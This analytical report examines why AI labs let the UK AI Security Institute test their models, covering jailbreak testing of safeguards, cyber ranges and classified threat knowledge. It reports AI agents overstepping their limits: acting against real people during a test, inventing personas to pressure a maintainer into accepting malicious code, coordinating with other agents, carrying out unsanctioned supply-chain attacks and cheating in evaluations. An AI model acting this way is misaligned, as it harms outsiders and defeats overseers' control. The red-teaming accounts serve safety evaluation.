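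A lab can't show a worried bank a British certificate, because none exists. But it can say that the British government tested its model, and many readers will assume the model passed.

Critics have accused the labs of borrowing a government's credibility in this way. When OpenAI offered the American institute early access in 2024, Schwartz wrote in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* that a government "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust and that OpenAI wouldn't want its rivals to get one first. Dataconomy saw the offer as a response to criticism, since OpenAI had recently disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI and lost prominent staff. The timing fits these explanations, but neither source had inside evidence of OpenAI's motive.

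The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that AISI's voluntary testing was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that AISI needed legal powers. If that was right, customers who trusted a model because AISI had tested it trusted it more than the test justified.

### How the labs report the results

In their September 2025 posts, both companies admitted that government testers had broken their safeguards several times. But the companies chose which failures to describe, and they reported fixes for nearly all of those. Anthropic described one exception, an attack it was still using to improve its defenses. OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and that "some" had led to various kinds of fixes, but it didn't say what happened to the rest.

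A company can be fairly comfortable publishing a weakness it has already fixed, because doing so makes it look honest and competent. Readers can't tell from the posts how many weaknesses remained.

OpenAI also reported AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work. That opinion does not break AISI's rule against endorsements, since a safeguard can improve a lot and still not be good enough, but a hurried reader may mistake it for approval. Anthropic's page listing its outside testers is a simpler case of borrowed credibility. It uses AISI's name to help show that the company keeps its promises, without mentioning what AISI found.

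OpenAI gave AISI less prominence when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with seven points about the model's safety, and none of them mentions AISI. A company that wanted the institute's name mainly for advertising would probably have included it there. The points also include an unflattering one, that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

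Another of the seven is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within what it is authorized to do. OpenAI based this partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. But on 28 September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

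Both results may be correct, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse in one dangerous situation. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favorable view of the model than one who also read AISI's. Gooding also reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had found Astra going beyond its permitted scope.

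It isn't always clear whether a test result is bad for a lab. In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. That finding is worrying because of what a criminal could do with the model, but it also shows customers that the model is very good. A finding of broken safeguards or deceptive behavior has no such benefit for the company.

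### When the publicity turns bad

AISI used to leave models unnamed, which protected the labs from most of this. In May 2024, it also wouldn't say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Publicity therefore can't explain why labs allowed tests that neither they nor AISI ever mentioned.

By 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was naming some models even when the results were embarrassing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that went wrong in July. Testers gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one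 of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from this and blamed its own test. It had left the agents connected to the internet, had no monitoring to catch such behavior as it happened, and had misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible within the rules. The developers' filters were also off, so the test didn't reflect what customers could use, but the British government had still reported that Anthropic's model tried to deceive a stranger.

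The best reply to the charge of borrowed credibility is that a test can produce a report like this. Economists call an action a costly signal if somebody who is bluffing would stand to lose too much by taking it. A used-car dealer who lets the buyer's own mechanic inspect a car takes a risk that a dealer with a bad engine would avoid. Similarly, a lab that lets AISI test its models risks public embarrassment, and a careless lab risks more. Customers who understand this are right to give a lab some credit for taking the test, whatever the results.

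A lab's offer to let a government test its models means much less if the lab can choose which models are tested, and labs can do this. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't let AISI test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. Anthropic made this decision only weeks after the incident report, even though it had won the GOV.UK work and had reason to keep the British government happy.

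Anthropic seems to have been avoiding another embarrassment, but there are other possible explanations. It had paused some outside cyber tests after the incident, and it was letting only selected American organizations use Mythos 5.1. That restriction isn't a sufficient explanation, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and AISI still tested it. Washington also objected to British testing that September, which makes the reason harder to determine.

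Anthropic also published unfavorable results from its own simulations. Ticong reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. A company intent on protecting its image would probably have withheld both figures, but the comparison also let Anthropic present its new model as an improvement on a test Anthropic had designed.

Refusing AISI had a downside too. The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's decision had caused concern in Whitehall, and other outlets picked up the story. The test works as a signal only if people notice when a lab skips it, and this time they did. There is no public evidence that Anthropic lost customers over it.

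Comparing what AISI tells a lab with what the lab then publishes would help show which view is right. A lab that was using the tests to gain credibility would publish the good findings and omit the bad ones, especially those it hadn't fixed. Outsiders can't currently make this comparison because both AISI and the labs publish selectively. AISI's policy in 2024 was to release only some of its results and withhold anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. If AISI published a dated list of every model it had tested before release, outsiders could at least see which tests the labs chose not to mention.

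A lab's behavior after an embarrassing report is also evidence about why it cooperates. The theory that Anthropic cooperates for the sake of its image will look weaker if the company gives AISI its next powerful model on the same terms as before, and much stronger if it does so only after AISI agrees to stop naming models.

The publication rules in the labs' private agreements with AISI would be the most direct evidence. If a lab can block a report it dislikes, the critics are largely right about borrowed credibility. But if AISI can publish over the lab's objection, the lab takes a real risk with each model it submits.

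## What government testers found in chemical, biological and cyber tests

AISI's capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Its safeguard tests measure how hard a user would have to work to get that help from a model designed to refuse. A lab can fix weak safeguards and sell a safer product, but if testers find that its model is very good at hacking, the lab may have to restrict sales, spend more on security and explain itself to ministers.

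If labs cooperate mainly for AISI's expertise, they should value the safeguard tests most. Those tests also have the clearest record of AISI finding problems and labs fixing them.

### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 the following month. ChatGPT Agent can research a question on the web, operate a browser and run code for its user, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI treated both products as possibly able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote in the *GPT-5* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but preferred to be cautious. Preventing such harm therefore depended heavily on the safeguards.

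AISI began attacking them in May. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting past a model's safety rules rather than tricks that work on one question. OpenAI gave the testers its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, in addition to the helpful-only models and unreleased safeguards. When AISI's results suggested that part of the system needed closer testing, OpenAI built a special configuration for it. They worked in rounds, with AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and AISI attacking again.

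AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all of them before release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI called the investigations "thorough and instructive".

In response to some of AISI's dozen or more reports on the two products, OpenAI changed the engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its filters. It also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks and tested its monitoring system against them to check whether changes had helped. AISI also found mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material through without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the model would probably have missed these mistakes.

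OpenAI also recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates, who submitted more than 100 attacks on ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 of the attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, but it considers AISI's work the real breakthrough and attributes it to AISI's unusually deep access.

That access makes it hard to judge AISI's skill, because private testers who had it might have found the same seven attacks. But OpenAI could have valued AISI partly because it has to trust somebody with the details of its safeguards, and a government institute that doesn't sell AI may be easier to trust than a company with other clients.

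The number of attacks that AISI didn't find is also unknown. AI Lab Watch pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* that once OpenAI had fixed what its outside testers found, nobody could tell how hard it would be to find something new. OpenAI reported that the model's training prevented harmful answers to 88% of the requests in one set and 97% in another, and that its monitor caught 84% in a third. A determined attacker could get past these safeguards more often than the test requests did.

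Late in the project, the safeguards had become harder to beat in practice, though AISI could still beat them. A universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many of OpenAI's warning flags. OpenAI had turned off bans for AISI, but an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing the attack.

Safeguards seem to have improved elsewhere too. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's reports and how much from the labs' own work.

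### Anthropic's filters

AISI and CAISI also found weaknesses in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks, when they tested them for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and fixed others by improving how the filters recognize disguised requests.

One jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. It could have blocked just that attack, but it decided that the attack had exposed a whole class of weakness. This is the best single piece of evidence for the expertise explanation, because a company doesn't rebuild a system over a trivial finding, and Anthropic presumably would have built the system differently from the start if its own staff had seen the problem.

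The testers also helped with questions beyond individual bugs, such as how much evidence Anthropic needed before relying on a claim about its safeguards and how quickly it could respond to an attack. They also built automated tools that improve an attack step by step. AISI has continued that kind of research, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any lab that promotes its filters as protection has a reason to work with the people who invent such techniques.

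Anthropic credits AISI and CAISI jointly, so outsiders can't tell which of them found what. In July 2025, CAISI, working by itself, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless, but then combined them with a weakness in the AI in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

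So in 2025 the labs could get this sort of help from an American agency. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, described the work behind the two companies' improvements as a partnership with AISI. If the two institutes worked as one team, a lab could gain testers by including the British one, without having to choose between them.

### What the models can do in biology and chemistry

AISI's capability findings were more alarming and less useful to the labs. According to the December 2025 announcement, AI systems now beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was once beyond them. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that in an earlier test, an Anthropic model with bioinformatics tools matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and altering DNA and protein sequences.

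The laboratory finding is the harder one for a software company to produce, since it presumably requires lab work. But OpenAI didn't need it to act, because it had already decided to treat ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as potentially dangerous without proof that they were.

The Anthropic test also showed that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. AISI noted that this matched earlier research on other systems. Anthropic could have learned this by trying the jailbreaks itself.

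### Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber tests raise the same problem, because the labs usually already know that their models are good at hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Airbus Protect (2026) explained that Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners who would use it for defense.

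AISI published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. It had tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of data. The model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range (simulated network) where a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts and was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

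The network was an easy target because it had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

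AISI probably had the model for some time before the announcement, because six days is very little time for ten long runs, the puzzles and a written account. AISI didn't give a start date.

Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but skeptics accused the company of exaggerating, so an independent opinion was of some use to it. AISI had been running cyber tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with older models on the same tasks, an advantage that Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* emphasized. The comparison supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance.

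Labs also can't easily compare models across companies. Anthropic can buy access to OpenAI's released models but can't get its unreleased ones with the filters switched off, whereas AISI can test both. This let AISI notice that progress in cyber capabilities was speeding up. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, lowered the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten the faster trend. Such findings help labs see where the whole industry is heading, though a lab can read most of them on AISI's website without sharing a model.

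### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two models had. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

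Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. An AI agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research computers. The builders of earlier ranges planted a route for the attacker to discover, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so the agent had to find one that AISI didn't know about. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defenses, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit*.

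The three OpenAI models that AISI tested had very different results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign that the models could do more than the test measured.

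AISI also gave reasons for caution. It tested the models without the safeguards used in the public versions. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it. AISI had switched off a built-in Windows security feature that didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use.

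AISI had misconfigured a router, which made the test easier still. The models could reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, though they still had no login details. AISI plans to correct this in the next version and test both starting positions.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks.

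OpenAI had already reached a similar conclusion. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. This is close to what the models did on Zero Energy, and OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra this rating before releasing it in September. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical before AISI published, in a system card that the blogger Zvi quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI may have seen AISI's results privately by then, but it already had GPT-6 Astra's rating to go on and is unlikely to have expected the newer model to be less capable.

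### Which models were unreleased

OpenAI said AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model went on sale about two weeks before AISI published. AISI had also tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch, in a different kind of simulation, but it isn't clear whether that model's Zero Energy runs came before or after September.

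| Model | Kind of test | Status when AISI tested it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Biological safeguards | Unreleased |
| GPT-5 | Biological safeguards | Unreleased for most of the work, which continued through the launch |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Filters against jailbreaks | Unreleased at first, with more testing afterward |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Never on general sale; probably unannounced when testing began |
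| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated attacks outside its permitted scope | Unreleased |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking on Zero Energy | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hacking on Zero Energy | Unreleased |

Early access mattered for the safeguard tests because OpenAI could patch the seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent before any customer could try them. It mattered less for the hacking tests, because AISI could have run Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra after the launch and learned almost the same thing, provided OpenAI still switched off the safeguards. Early results could still have persuaded OpenAI to delay the launch or tighten the restrictions. OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, but didn't say that AISI's results were the reason.

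### Could the labs have found these things themselves?

To replace the AI Security Institute (AISI), a lab would need people who know both AI and a field like biosecurity, realistic tests, and testers with enough distance from the lab to notice what its own staff take for granted. AISI provides all three for free. According to AISI leaders writing about its first year, its staff had spent thousands of hours building tests by November 2024.

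A successful run on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars, while building the range took a specialist company and a government agency five months. It therefore makes sense for a lab to use someone else's range. But the range was too easy for the newest models the first time AISI used it, so the labs can't rely on AISI to stay ahead of their models.

The labs could also afford to build their own simulated networks or pay somebody to do it. SpecterOps, which helped AISI, is a private company. So is Irregular, which worked with AISI on a study of how much computing power testers should allow a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack. That is arguably better evidence than a result on a simulated network, because the database is real. METR and Apollo Research independently test for other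 dangers, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. OpenAI used FAR.AI, a private research organization, to test ChatGPT Agent.

Labs can therefore get almost everything AISI provides from other suppliers. AISI's advantage is that it provides these things together and free of charge, and that several rival labs trust it. This convenience can explain why a lab agrees to work with AISI. It explains less well why a lab would continue if cooperation became burdensome, since the lab could then pay a private tester instead.

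OpenAI and Anthropic also objected to the lack of common standards between AISI and CAISI, according to Raconteur. Labs have to do extra work when the two institutes use different methods. Even a free test takes up engineers' time, and the OpenAI staff who built AISI's special configurations could have worked on something else.

AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations, though a lab might have found this anyway. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes continued even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was off limits, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It may have suspected that it was in a simulation, and AISI ran it without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

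OpenAI then canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. AISI had measured nearly the same fault in GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI found it in GPT-6.1 Astra with its own tests. AISI's figures may have made OpenAI more careful, though there is no public evidence either way. The case at least shows that OpenAI can detect this kind of problem and cancel a launch over it without waiting for a government.

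The evidence that government testers offered useful expertise is thus much stronger for safeguards than for capabilities. Labs changed their filters because of what the testers found, and in one case rebuilt them. In capability tests, AISI usually confirms a danger that the lab has already announced. Confirmation can still be useful, because a lab's own team may underrate a model by stopping a test too soon, and AISI has shown that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power. But if a capability test only gives a lab a number it already roughly knew, the lab probably agreed to it for some other reason as well.

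Labs may have an innocent reason to allow both. A lab that wants help with its filters from the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have to accept the capability tests too, even if it would rather not have a government publish how well its model can hack. AISI said in 2025 that its purpose is to inform governments about AI's risks as well as to help developers.

### The cost of a test that goes wrong

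AISI's own testing became dangerous in July 2026, when agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models went beyond a hacking test and acted against real people. The agents' activity lasted from 25 July until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then, one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents had found the messages and used the accounts that agent left behind.

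AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admitted that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its own findings should have prompted it to reconsider internet access sooner. In April it had described how an agent in one of its test environments worked out which organization was running it, and on 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it had reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

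According to OpenAI, AISI told the company about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. AISI made the incident public the next day. It also searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behavior it might have missed, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. It suspended its riskiest tests until October. On 1 October it published an account of its new security measures and the work still to do.

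This gave the labs serious reason to doubt AISI's expertise, because a lab that hands over a model with its filters off relies on the tester to contain it, and AISI had failed to. The suspension was also badly timed, as AISI's most dangerous tests were on hold when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, though AISI had examined the model in simulations before the launch.

Private testers have had the same problem. Anthropic found four similar incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A lab that left AISI for a private company wouldn't necessarily be safer. AISI asked METR to independently review what had gone wrong.

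AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The router mistake shows that its staff could still set up a test wrongly, but this time the error only made the result less accurate.

OpenAI's reaction suggests that it still wanted outside testing. It said it aimed to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and called for better monitoring, clear rules on when to stop a test and faster notice of incidents. It then let AISI test the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual cyber safeguards, only months after AISI had lost control of another OpenAI model. OpenAI had evidently decided that AISI's repairs were good enough, or had other reasons to accept the risk.

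## What classified threat knowledge adds

A private testing company can hire people as skilled as AISI's, but it normally can't see what intelligence agencies know about weapons programs and state hackers. When the British government founded the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can test for national security dangers, because such tests need "very sensitive knowledge". If that was right, labs had a good reason to work with a government, though not necessarily a foreign one.

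### How a secret can enter a test

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to produce a step-by-step recipe for anthrax. Somebody has to judge whether such a recipe would work. A biologist can spot many of the mistakes, but the problem that made a real weapons program fail may be classified, because anyone who learned of it could avoid it. Officials can't explain it to lab employees without a security clearance, who may not lawfully hold that information.

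A government tester can use classified threat knowledge without revealing it to the lab. The tester starts by working out how a particular attacker could cause harm and where the attacker would need help. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modeling and wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Experts then write questions about the difficult steps and a marking guide listing what a correct answer must contain. People or another AI model mark the tested model's answers. The lab doesn't need to see the guide and may receive only a verdict, for example that its model would help a trained chemist but not a beginner.

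But a tester's question can itself reveal a secret. If it mentions an unusual ingredient, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the ingredient matters. According to TIME, British officials didn't yet know in 2023 whether labs would move their models to government computers secure enough to test for nuclear secrets. The labs didn't, and AISI's testers relied on harmless substitutes for classified material. Geoffrey Irving explained that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

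Irving's method works better for testing skills than for testing knowledge of specific facts. AISI can test whether a model is good at planning experiments by asking about a harmless virus, but it can't use a harmless question to find out whether the model knows a particular secret about a nuclear weapon. Even when testing skills, AISI has to check with subject experts that its substitute questions are realistic. Classified knowledge can therefore help AISI choose questions and interpret answers, but AISI can't put the most sensitive questions to a model on a lab's computers.

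A finding without details is also of limited use to a lab. If AISI reports that a model could help a chemical weapons program but can't say which answers are dangerous, the lab may have to block a lot of ordinary chemistry or restrict who can use the model. In October 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might involve national security. It listed its ability to use national security information as a benefit to governments, separately from the benefits of testing for companies.

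### What British intelligence contributes

AISI employs people who have worked with secrets. Its staff include people from British intelligence agencies, weapons inspectors and code breakers, according to The New York Times. Adam Beaumont, then its interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. AISI had already reported in May 2024 that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had joined its advisory board.

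GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also helps with testing. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute's new focus would build on the NCSC's expertise, according to SecurityInformed. AISI later consulted the NCSC while building its harder cyber ranges, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

This doesn't show that AISI used classified information to build those ranges. The NCSC knows what a well-defended company network looks like, but so does SpecterOps, the private company that helped build one of them. Intelligence about how a hostile state's hackers work would be harder to replace. AISI could use it to decide which attacks to simulate, but there is no public evidence that it has.

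The AI Safety Institute (AISI) relied on private companies for its earliest research on misuse. The security company Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks, and its experts judged how well AI models performed them. Faculty AI helped test whether users could get past safeguards, as AISI reported in February 2024. Ministers therefore exaggerated when they wrote that only governments could run tests related to national security. A government may be needed for the most sensitive part of a test, but private specialists can do much of the rest.

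Security clearance is another obstacle. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* warns that British clearance rules can prevent experts who haven't lived in the country for long from joining classified discussions. AISI recruits internationally, and an American leads the red team that attacks models' safeguards. Some of the people best at breaking models may be unable to see the intelligence that would show them what to look for, though AISI can pair them with cleared colleagues.

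The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its unpublished research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The New York Times. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* mentions threat experts who question models in realistic scenarios. Some of their findings may be too sensitive to publish because they draw on intelligence, but AISI would also have to withhold a lab's trade secrets or a jailbreak that still works.

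### What labs can get at home

The best evidence that classified knowledge can improve a safeguard comes from the United States. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA's experts could presumably ask the model real questions there instead of harmless substitutes.

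After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build a filter.

The two sides then had to check the filter while protecting NNSA's secrets and the conversations of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, ran the filter on them and sent NNSA the results. NNSA's experts checked whether the filter had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

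Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. Such prompts are rare among real users, so the test was a poor guide to how many innocent people the filter would flag. When Anthropic tried the filter on some of Claude's real conversations, it flagged harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system recognized these as harmless by looking at several flagged conversations together. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

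Anthropic said it went to NNSA because a private company would struggle to judge nuclear risks alone. This strongly suggests that at least one lab wanted classified knowledge. But Anthropic got that knowledge from its own government, and in a more useful form than a verdict on the risks.

Other American agencies can offer something similar. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government may take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then but didn't say whether any used classified information.

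In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Under his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to need special attention. Labs can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the voluntary framework was complete by early August. But later that month it was unclear whether companies had begun providing models through it, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

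A lab might not learn much from this process, because the order tells officials to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that labs can't see or contest the benchmark. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but warns that developers without clearance may never find out how their own models scored. AISI has at least shown that it can give labs detailed reports they can act on, though its published examples concern jailbreaks, not classified threats.

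The NSA also has its own uses for models that are good at hacking. According to Defense One, it was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A lab may prefer a tester like AISI, which doesn't run hacking operations. But AISI works with British agencies that do, so the lab can't be sure that what AISI learns will be used only for safety.

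### What London could add

Access to secrets alone doesn't explain why a US lab would go to the UK's AISI, because the NSA and NNSA already hold the relevant American ones. AISI has a larger budget and staff than CAISI, which is an advantage, but the NSA and NNSA are much bigger than either. AISI's size matters mainly because it puts a large team of AI specialists in the same organization as people with intelligence experience. This combination is useful because an intelligence agency may know exactly what an attacker needs and still be bad at getting a model to provide it.

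Britain may also have access to American intelligence. The two countries belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, said its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and based on this alliance. So AISI's tests might draw on intelligence from both countries. But if the allies share their most important intelligence, a lab could get much of it from the US government alone. The alliance may matter more to a lab as reassurance that the US government won't mind the British seeing the lab's models.

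A second opinion could still be valuable, because intelligence about weapons programs is often incomplete and analysts in two countries may disagree about what an attacker lacks. If AISI and an American agency both find a model dangerous, a lab has more reason to believe the finding, provided they didn't rely on the same intelligence.

AISI also still publishes some of its results. CAISI has stopped, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) mentions reports that it was told to. CEPA argues that other governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments. A British report that those governments can read could improve the reputation of a lab that sells to them, but this benefit doesn't depend on British secrets.

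Britain was ready to test models earlier than the United States in some fields. AISI had been running cyber tests since 2023, while Trump didn't order the classified benchmark until June 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Britain had no such lead on nuclear weapons, since NNSA began testing Claude when AISI was only a few months old.

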